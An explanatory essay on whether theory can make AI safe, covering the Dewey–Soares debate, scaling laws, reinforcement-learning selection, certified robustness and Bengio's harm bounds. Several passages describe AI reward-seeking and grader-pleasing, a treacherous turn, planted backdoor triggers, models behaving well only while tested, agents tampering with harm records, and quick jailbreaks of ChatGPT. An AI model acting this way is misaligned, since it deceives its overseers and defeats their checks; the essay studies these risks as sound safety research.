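His main evidence was a missing precedent. He looked for a case in which someone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one, and he found none. The closest thing to such a set was AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI acts in steps. At each step *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ and receives an observation and a reward *r*ₖ, together written *e*ₖ. If the last step is *m*, its choice at step *t* is

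$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program *q* that, on a universal computer *U*, would turn the agent's actions into a given history of observations and rewards. It weights these programs by length, as the Jupiter-sized computer did, and the total measures how plausible that history is. AIXI multiplies this total by the reward still to come, then works backwards to the present, summing over the world's possible responses and choosing the agent's best action at each step. Nobody can compute this even in principle, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce an answer.

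Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI had been a useful source of inspiration, but he thought MIRI needed a much stronger recommendation than that. In theory, someone might describe a neural network that predicts its next input as approximating AIXI's way of predicting, but he expected the two to differ so much in practice that the description would not help anyone see how the network might fail. He also counted it against MIRI's research that few AI researchers, including the outside professors who had reviewed five of its papers for Open Philanthropy, were enthusiastic about it. He saw a weakness in this argument, because MIRI's work on decision theory had not won over many philosophers either, even though he thought it was very good philosophy.

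Dewey put numbers on these doubts. He gave about a 20% chance that the theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI in time if it matured and people did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research, so he expected the alternatives to make the theory unnecessary in about half the cases where it would otherwise have helped. He still wanted someone to fund a modest amount of this work, because few others would and a 10% chance is not negligible when the stakes are this high.

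Dewey instead favoured learning to reason from humans, an idea he took largely from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Developers would train a system directly to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a chain of steps that people had endorsed. Christiano argued that the system would not need to understand people perfectly, since even a vague understanding is enough to know that they don't want to be killed. Dewey also wanted systems that recognise unfamiliar situations and check with a person before acting in them.

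Dewey expected to find out if this approach had a gap that only theory could fill. He thought some informative failures would probably appear before systems were powerful enough to do enormous harm, though he did not think this was guaranteed. He was fairly sure that some failures would not appear early, such as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops doing so once it is strong enough.

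### What Soares replied

In the comments, Soares called Dewey's version of the argument a decent summary but changed the step about minor mistakes. He was worried about choices that look small early in a design but make the finished system extremely hard to align, though he did not think advanced AI would have to be bug-free or proven safe. His example of such a choice came from the C programming language, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of recording its length at the start. A carelessly written program can overwrite memory beyond the space set aside for the text, and attackers have exploited such errors ever since.

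This is a good example of how hard an early choice can be to undo. It is a weaker argument for theory, because the designers of C could have stored the length instead without any new mathematics. They had no reason to expect decades of attacks. Programmers have also had those decades to find and patch the errors, the opportunity Soares feared they would not get with AI.

Soares and Dewey seem to have disagreed less about whether problems would be visible than about whether people could fix them late in development. Soares thought that if a careful team failed, the most likely outcomes were that it could not build AGI at all, or that it could easily see its system was misaligned but could not work out how to fix it in a reasonable time. The early failures Dewey described would alert a team in the second position to the problem but would not necessarily help the team solve it.

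Soares also conceded that AIXI had had little influence. He said it combines ideas the field was already using, including a penalty for complexity and a search through a tree of possible actions, so someone who knows the parts gains little from the combination. The formula matches this description, since its weights are the penalty and its alternating sums and maxima are the search. He pointed instead to the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as useful basic theory. Dewey had found no successes among complete accounts of reasoning, but Soares's examples each cover only one part of the subject. The lack of precedent Dewey identified is therefore strong evidence against hoping for another AIXI, but weaker evidence against hoping for a theory of logical uncertainty alone.

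### How Dewey's forecasts have turned out

Dewey said he would be very surprised if learning from people did not apply to early advanced systems, and he was right. The systems that became dominant learn from human writing and then from human judgements of their answers. Their developers did not derive them from AIXI or anything like it.

That does not show that his safety argument was right, because the argument depended on people endorsing the steps of a system's reasoning. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which in mathematics and programming can reward a model simply for reaching a correct result, so the model may pick up steps that no person has approved. Checking in when unsure also requires good calibration, and ChatGPT's overconfident forecasts about geometry problems suggest that models can still badly misjudge their abilities.

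Nobody can score Dewey's estimates of 20% and 10%, because both were conditional on the theory reaching maturity, which it never did. Even if it had, a single outcome could not have refuted either number. His expectation of early failures has come true in the sense that current systems fail often and in public, and developers learn from those failures. It is still unknown whether the most dangerous failures will also come early, because people who expect a treacherous turn and people who don't would both predict that it has not happened yet.

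### Whether practice could stay ahead for good

LeCun and Dewey both left room for theory to catch up. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that for large language models practice comes first and "may permanently outpace" theory. The central argument is a proof by contradiction. Cheng takes a full explanation of a language model to be a set of human-readable rules that describe its behaviour on every input. If such rules existed, they would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that engineers built by turning specialists' knowledge into if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the rules cannot exist and that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones nobody can explain.

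Cheng's proof doesn't work because it needs a claim about all possible rules, and the history of expert systems covers only the rules that people wrote by hand. Rules that match a language model do exist, because the model runs on a digital computer as a finite list of arithmetic steps. A person could follow any one of these steps, though nobody could take in the whole list. If Cheng replies that "human-readable" means short enough to understand, the conclusion is only that no short set of rules reproduces everything a language model does, which is plausible but much less dramatic.

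A theory of reliability would not have to predict everything a system does. For example, an engineer can prove that a lift will never open its doors between floors without knowing which floor it will visit next.

Cheng also argues that human tools of thought, including mathematical formulas, are discrete, while everything in a neural network affects everything else continuously. But people invented calculus for quantities that change continuously and depend on each other. LeCun's three bodies are an example, since each one constantly pulls on the other two.

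The historical evidence is better. Cheng points out that between 1948, when Shannon published information theory, and 2020, no theory predicted that a program trained only to guess the next word would learn to reason. Practice clearly came first there, but that does not mean it always will. In Cheng's own comparison, farming is ten thousand years old and molecular biology only a few decades old, but the theory did eventually arrive. A more modest version of the claim seems possible, which is that developers replace their models so quickly that researchers are always explaining a retired one. Whether that is true depends on how much of the theory carries over from one model to the next, which would have to be tested by experiment.

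Cheng wants to supplement building and testing with limits on what models can do, enforced through permissions and physical isolation, because nobody can tell an aligned model from one that only acts aligned without seeing what it is doing inside. Countries protect nuclear warheads this way rather than relying on the guards' good character. But a permission system protects people only if its designers know what it will block, so this plan still requires understanding the restrictions, if not the model. Cheng also grants that partial knowledge of a network's workings is valuable for safety, even if a complete explanation is out of reach.

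## The case for a science of training that grows with practice

LeCun replied to the alchemy speech as if Rahimi had asked for theorems. Rahimi had prepared the talk with Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist who shared the award. The following week, they wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that the most important part of rigour was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories".

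### Asking why it worked

Rahimi and Recht complained that empiricism in machine learning had come to mean beating benchmarks, or trying things until something worked. They wanted controlled experiments, like those physicists run, to find out why a complicated system behaves as it does. They did not object to invention, but thought researchers should use "because it worked" as a justification only as a last resort. According to Synced, Rahimi credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, but alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold. People who keep whatever seems to work can end up with both true and false beliefs and no way to tell which are which.

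To show how fragile gradient descent is, Rahimi and Recht's talk included a case where training broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague then traced the failure to the effect of the rounding on Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of past squared gradients, and a setting of 0.999 determines how much of the old average is kept at each step. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1. Adam divides by one minus a power of that setting, so it was now dividing by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug, but they stood by two other cases, in which changing only the order in which a computer added up numbers led training to a very different solution. Someone had to investigate why the run had failed to distinguish the bug from the real fragility, but they didn't need a theorem to do so.

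They also pointed out that practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. An algorithm that reduces training error faster can then do worse on new data, because people chose the network to suit the old algorithm. This makes it harder to make systems reliable by improving one part at a time.

LeCun had defended the use of methods that nobody can yet explain, and Rahimi and Recht did not object to that. The work they wanted is still scarce. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains that research has split between chasing leaderboards and proving theorems about idealised networks, and asks that each idea come with a pattern it predicts in real models and an experiment designed to look for that pattern. One example is a theory of extremely wide networks, which implies that a real network will at first behave like a much simpler, linear approximation of itself,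 then drift away from it as it learns. The wider the network, the closer the initial match should be. Researchers trained networks alongside their linear approximations and saw this pattern.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that results like this are starting to add up to a theory. They are optimistic partly because programmers write a network's update rule themselves and can record every weight at every step, whereas astronomers had to infer the laws of motion from the movements of planets. The difficulty is that billions of weights change together in response to data that nobody knows how to describe simply.

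They offer five lines of evidence.

| Line of evidence | An example | What researchers have learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases are simple enough to solve exactly | Networks without their nonlinear steps | Training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first, one after another |
| Very large networks simplify | Networks of infinite width | The scale of a network's output decides whether it learns new features or barely changes inside |
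| Aggregate quantities follow simple laws | Scaling laws | Error falls predictably with size, data and computing power |
| Theorists can untangle the training settings | Learning rates that carry over between sizes | How the best setting moves as a network grows |
| Different systems behave alike | Similar internal representations in different models | Which phenomena call for a general explanation |

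Work on the "edge of stability" belongs to the third line, and it is a good example of measurement and theory taking turns. Gradient descent takes steps downhill, and the learning rate *η* sets their size. Near the bottom of a valley whose curvature is *s*, the loss at distance *x* from the lowest point is about ½*sx*², and one step changes the distance to

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta s)\,x$$

If *s* is greater than 2/*η*, the factor in brackets is less than −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and training should diverge. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpest curvature in real networks during training and found that it rose to about 2/*η* and stayed there. The textbook calculation explained the threshold but not how training avoids diverging there. Other theorists later found that as the swings grow, finer features of the loss push the network towards regions of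 lower curvature, which shrinks the swings. Their equations now predict the path of training closely, at least when each step uses the whole dataset. Nobody has explained quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues set seven aims for the finished theory. It should be fundamental, starting from the training rule, and mathematical. It should be predictive, so that simple, repeatable experiments can check each major claim. It should be comprehensive, covering the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in a single account. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers in the way physics is, and humble, meaning that its users know where it stops applying.

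Usefulness seems the most distant of these, because practitioners still make little use of theory. Simon and colleagues can point to exceptions, two of them substantial.

### A learning rate that carries over

Engineers have to choose a learning rate before training starts. If it is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. The best value for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and nobody can afford to train a very large network dozens of times to find the right one.

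The reason the best value moves is a matter of how sums grow. A neuron in a layer of width *n* adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight. At the start the weights are random, so the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and the total grows only as √*n*. Starting weights of about 1/√*n* therefore keep it steady at any width. Training destroys the cancellation, because every weight moves in whatever direction helps with the current examples. Under Adam each weight moves by roughly *η*, so the neuron's total shifts by about

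$$\Delta h=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta w_j\,x_j\;\sim\;\eta\,n$$

At the same learning rate, each training step changes what a network 8,192 neurons wide computes by 32 times as much as it does for a network 256 neurons wide. The maximal update parameterisation corrects this by dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, *n*, and scaling the output layer's weights by 1/*n* instead of the usual 1/√*n*. Each step then changes what every layer computes by about the same amount at any width, so the best learning rate stays roughly the same as the network widens.

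Theorists found this by studying networks as their width goes to infinity. In the first version, which used the 1/√*n* scaling throughout, the hidden layers barely changed during training and the network learned no new features. Simon and colleagues explain that shrinking the output further forces the weights to move more to compensate, so even an infinitely wide network learns features.

Greg Yang and colleagues reported the practical result in 2022, in *Tensor Programs V*. They searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used them without further tuning on one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the search used only 7% as much compute as training the large model once. In a second test, they transferred settings from a model with 13 million parameters to BERT-large, a language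 model with 350 million, and beat its published results. The tuning used as much compute in total as one training run of BERT-large.

Nobody can build an infinitely wide network or a computer the size of Jupiter, but studying infinitely wide networks has led to instructions for real machines. Dewey looked for such instructions in MIRI's field and did not find them. One difference is that a researcher can double a network's width and measure whether it has moved closer to the infinite ideal. This approach relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They concede that nobody has proved the hypothesis or even made it precise, but they say that a general benefit from finite size would refute it if no one could get that benefit in any other way.

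Yang and colleagues could not derive the best learning rate from the theory, so they still found it by trial and error, on a model small enough that each trial took little compute. The theory also made the training process more dependable, but not necessarily the trained model, because a network that trains smoothly can still give wrong answers with high confidence.

### Scaling laws and the bend in 2026

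A language model's pretraining, the first stage of its training, consists of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for this loss in 2022:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because the next word in a text can't be predicted with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* come from fitting the curve to several hundred training runs. The published values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, so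 doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the number of training tokens cuts the third by 18%.

DeepMind already had a model called Gopher. The formula implied that the company should have used the same computing power, which is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, to train a smaller model on much more text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
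|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their scaling law by training Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on most tasks at a quarter of the size. So a scaling law found by measurement can correct expensive training practices.

A scaling law is a summary of measurements. Simon and colleagues report that no existing framework can robustly predict its exponents in advance for realistic networks and data. Zhao (2026) notes more generally in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law can summarise behaviour without supplying a complete causal mechanism. Without a mechanism, it is hard to know when the law will stop applying.

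In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI had tested each model on the same sample of code from its codebase, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

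Scaling laws predict that progress will slow. Each doubling of resources removes a fixed share of the remaining loss, so steady growth in resources brings smaller and smaller improvements. If OpenAI's progress did not slow, either its resources suddenly grew much faster or better methods changed the constants in the laws, which hold only for one family of models and one way of training them. Similarly, Boyle's law says that the pressure and volume of a gas are inversely proportional, but this holds only while the temperature stays the same. Someone who had never thought about temperature would find the exceptions baffling.

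In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power available. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the earlier data similarly, since GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before, but he also takes the graph as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating. He relays concerns that the test sample is small, as well as the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If nobody corrected for that, the early decline could look flatter than it was and the ratio of 7.1 would be too high, but a change in 2024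 could not have produced a drop in 2026.

According to gw, the scaling laws may be sound but still gave no warning, because they describe what a given amount of effort will achieve, not when a company will make that effort or find a better method.

A second gap lies between a model's loss and what it can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said of OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

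Pachocki nevertheless wants AI companies to use loss as a safety measure. They would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led some of the early work on scaling laws in 2020. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool, good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but he saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. One, in Lorica's summary, is that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has its own alignment problems.

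### What reinforcement learning selects for

During reinforcement learning, a model might learn to produce whatever the grader rewards instead of solving the problems it is given, much as the video-game agent learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research ask which training pressures make some traits more common. They want to replace the mostly verbal arguments on the subject with quantitative ones, and they call their framework Trait Selection Decomposition.

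The arithmetic of selection is easiest to see in a much simpler case than theirs. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a model's attempts show some trait. Those attempts earn an average reward of *r*₁, the others earn *r*₀, and each round of training makes the model repeat attempts in proportion to their reward. After one round the fraction is

$$p' = \frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the trait's frequency as the prior. If attempts with the trait receive 20% more reward, a trait found in 1% of attempts reaches about half of them after 25 rounds and 99% after 50. The trait can spread even if it is only correlated with whatever causes the higher reward. A trait that never appears can't spread, for the same reason that the engineer with the broken test bench could never discover it.

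Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with total computing held constant, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake. If 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced for 100 rounds. With 100 kinds of task, that falls to ten rounds, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward is reinforced for all 1,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar conclusion from a toy model: even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety in training can make it dominate. The prediction is uncomfortable because developers add variety partly to make models more general.

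The researchers report checking the framework against several training pipelines and models. That is encouraging, but people can explain a past change correctly and still be unable to predict the next one. The prediction about variety could more easily turn out to be wrong, but it would be more useful if it held.

Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo and OpenAI, took versions of o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One course project on a different model cannot overturn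 the original result. But a quantitative theory ought to predict which training runs produce reward-seekers, so the two results together test it better than either alone.

A different theory addresses when such changes happen. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that agents move from simple policies that miss a lot of reward to complex ones that miss little. In a gridworld, a small simulated maze-like environment, the shift happened in sudden steps separated by plateaus. Large models are very different from gridworld agents and may not behave the same way. If they do, a safety test run during a plateau would be weak evidence of how the model will behave after the next step.

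### Averages and rare cases

The main objection to this approach is that it predicts averages, while reliability often depends on rare cases. Suppose one token in a million is a disaster that adds 10 to the loss at that token. The average loss rises by 0.00001, which is about 2,000 times smaller than the change OpenAI's models showed in a slow year.

Simon and colleagues accept a good part of this. They expect their theory to break down in small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this in exchange for having the right simple picture elsewhere. They argue that a theory that described everything would be like a map as big as the world. They look for the details in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. They compare that field to biology and their own to physics, and they think a theory of how training forms a network's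 internal features could give interpretability firmer foundations. They add that regulators will struggle to govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

That is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves the hardest part of reliability to another young field. Research on selection suggests a better answer. The frequency of even a rare harmful habit is an average, so a theory of averages can track it. If a habit appeared in one attempt in a million, a tester who examined 10,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of missing it. With the same 20% advantage in reward, and enough attempts for it to appear at all, the habit would spread to half of all attempts in about 76 rounds. Someone who had measured the advantage could warn of this long before ordinary testing detected the habit.

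But that person would need to have thought of the habit first, and Dewey understood MIRI to be most worried about problems nobody has thought of. The frequencies also describe ordinary use, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Someone who has learned how to cause a failure that happens once in a billion normal requests may be able to cause it every time.

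## The case for systems that carry their own guarantees

Testing samples the inputs a system is likely to meet, while a proof about every input in some range also covers any that an attacker might pick from that range. Some researchers therefore want to build theory into the system, so that each output or action comes with a proved bound on how wrong or harmful it can be. Engineers can already attach two such guarantees to an ordinary neural network without knowing how it works inside, so at least some guarantees don't require a theory of how networks reason or learn.

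### Conformal prediction

Suppose a model uses a photograph of a skin condition to assign a probability to each possible diagnosis. A doctor doesn't trust the probabilities, but she wants a list of diagnoses that includes the right one 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns any model's output into such a list.

The doctor collects 99 photographs that the model did not train on and whose correct diagnoses she knows. She scores each photograph as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. She sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as her cut-off. For a new patient, she lists every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, she lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

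The proof only requires counting. The correct diagnosis for the new patient also has a score, though the doctor can't see it yet. If the 100 patients could equally well have arrived in any order, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The correct diagnosis is on the list whenever the rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90%. With *n* examples and an error target of *α*, the same argument works if the cut-off is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up.

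Statisticians call this assumption about order "exchangeability", and distribution shift breaks it. If the clinic buys a new camera, the new patients' scores may all be higher than the old ones, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. The method has extensions for some kinds of shift, but someone has to know or estimate how the data have changed.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If nine patients in ten have a common complaint that is always on the list, and the tenth has a rare one that is never on it, coverage is exactly 90% but every patient with the rare complaint gets a wrong list. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of 99 photographs. Depending on her set, a doctor's long-run coverage could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%, and an easy set will give her a cut-off that is too low. Even a poor model can reach 90%, but only with lists too long to be useful.

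### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can often make a network misclassify a photograph by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Researchers proposed many defences and tested them against the attacks they knew. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences without proofs of robustness that a leading conference had accepted. They broke six completely and one partly before the conference met.

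This is good evidence for Soares's claim that people without a formal account of a problem may be unable to tell whether they are making progress. Most of those teams wrongly thought they were. But better testing, not a theorem, exposed their mistakes, and one of the surviving defences remained useful. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) still rated adversarial training, in which the network practises on attacked images, as the most successful unproved defence.

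Cohen and his co-authors wanted a defence that no later attack could break. They worked on randomised smoothing, which other researchers had recently proposed, and proved a stronger guarantee for it. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and gives the answer that the network chooses most often. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the network puts at least a share *p*_A of the noisy copies in the winning class, and at most *p*_B in any other class. Then no change to the picture smaller than *R* can alter the winner, where

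$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the network changes its answer at a flat boundary perpendicular to the cloud's movement. Cohen and colleagues calculated how far the cloud can move in that case before the winning class is no longer the most common answer.

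If *σ* is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.9 and *p*_B is 0.1, then *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. An attacker could change 1,000 pixels by about 5 each, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, without changing the answer. If the network gave the same answer on 99% of the noisy copies, *R* would rise only to 1.16. Nobody can compute *p*_A and *p*_B exactly for a neural network, so the computer estimates them by sampling, and the result holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty.

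Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right and for which the proof rules out any successful attack within the radius. Cohen and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

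More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, which is why the last column falls. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating model to clean up the noisy copies before classifying them. Cohen and colleagues had already proved that *p*_A and *p*_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, so the improvement came from engineering better networks rather than new theory.

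Even 71% is well below what people expect of a classifier that nobody is attacking, and the guarantee covers only tiny changes. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees changes its pixels far more than the radius allows, although a person would barely notice.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want assurance about what a system does to the world, which is much harder to describe than a set of pixels. Their scheme has a world model, a specification and a verifier. Suppose a neural network steers a robot around a warehouse. The world model describes the robot's speed and braking, and assumes that a person may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it is within half a metre of anyone.

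A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs one second and one metre to stop. A person walking towards it covers two metres in that second. A verifier can therefore prove that the robot meets the specification if a simple controller applies the brakes whenever someone comes within 3.5 metres. The network can plan any route, because the proof doesn't depend on the route.

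The model of people in this example is deliberately crude. Most people don't walk straight at robots, but the proof covers those who do. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models, where possible, to include more behaviour than will really occur. They also want the models to represent uncertainty even when people can't put a probability on it.

Proponents accept several strengths of guarantee. The strongest is a proof that the system meets its specification on every input. A weaker one is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of such a limit that approaches the right value as computing power grows. Accepting this last kind is a large concession, because the estimate could be too low at any given amount of computing power.

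They argue against relying on testing partly because users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. They also point out that someone could plant a cryptographically hard-to-find trigger in a model, and that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. They discuss ways to strengthen testing, but expect it always to depend on the test conditions being similar enough to real use.

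Nobody has a world model for a general-purpose assistant. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but describes models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct. It also lists the alternative of extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as code that people can verify. This would work for only some of the network's knowledge, because the rest, like a person's ability to recognise a face, can't be written down as explicit steps.

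### A bound on harm from many theories

If nobody can write the world model by hand, a machine might learn one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines what guarantee would be possible in that case.

In one thought experiment, each member of a committee holds a different theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the correct member could be outvoted. If the most worried member decides, the committee will never underestimate the danger, but it may never do anything. The compromise is to listen to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible, using Bayes' rule to measure plausibility.

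Let *D* be the data so far, *τ*\* the true theory and *H* the harm. For each theory, multiply its posterior by the probability of harm that it predicts for the proposed action *x*, and call the theory with the largest product *τ̃*. The true theory's product can't be larger than this, so dividing both products by the true theory's posterior gives

$$P(H\mid x,\tau^{*},D)\;\le\;\frac{P(\tilde\tau\mid D)}{P(\tau^{*}\mid D)}\;P(H\mid x,\tilde\tau,D)$$

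If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it. The fraction is then at most one, so the true risk is no higher than the risk that *τ̃* predicts. But the result sets no limit on how long this takes, and an agent that acts on the world changes the source of its own data, which violates the assumption of an unchanging source.

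For that more realistic case, the proof starts from how a rival theory gains ground. Each new observation *z* multiplies the odds of the rival against the truth by *P*_rival(*z*)/*P*_true(*z*). When *z* really comes from the true theory, the average of this ratio is at most

$$\sum_z P_{\text{true}}(z)\,\frac{P_{\text{rival}}(z)}{P_{\text{true}}(z)}=\sum_z P_{\text{rival}}(z)=1$$

So the odds against the true theory don't grow on average, and neither does one divided by its posterior probability. A positive quantity that doesn't grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. With at least 95% probability, then, the true theory's posterior always stays above a twentieth of its prior. When it does, a guard that takes into account every theory above that level will include the true one, so the true risk can't exceed the highest risk that any of those theories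 predicts.

This theorem covers shifting data, which conformal prediction in its basic form does not. It requires the true theory to have a prior above zero, so it would not have helped the engineer with the broken test bench. A guard based on it can also be extremely cautious. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a guard set to 95% confidence has to let any theory with a posterior above about one in 20,000 block an action.

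Bengio and colleagues tested this number of theories in a game. An agent chose among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 turns, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. When even very unlikely theories could trigger a veto, the guard blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When only fairly likely theories could trigger a veto, the guard did about as well as one that averaged all the theories' predictions. The least cautious guards overestimated the danger for most arms but usually underestimated it for arms with a 50% chance of exploding.

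A guard that knew the true theory and allowed any action with less than a 10% chance of an explosion still lost many agents, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns is a 93% risk overall.

The researchers also considered an agent that tampers with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, a theory that predicts real harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, so more data can't show which is correct. A cautious guard would keep considering both. If tampering also counts as harm under the theory of real harm, the guard can block the first attempt.

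Several problems remain before anyone could use the bound on a real system. A machine would have to approximate the posterior over an enormous space of theories and search that space for cautious theories while the agent waits. The theorem covers only the exact posterior, not a neural network's estimate of it, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's answer to that last problem is to train the estimator so that it has no reason to mislead anyone. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compared current training to training an actor, who learns to imitate people and then to please them. He wants to train something more like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say. A psychologist, he says in *Introducing LawZero*, can study a sociopath without acting like one. This predictor, which he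 calls Scientist AI, could check actions an untrusted agent proposes, because forecasting harm does not require having goals.

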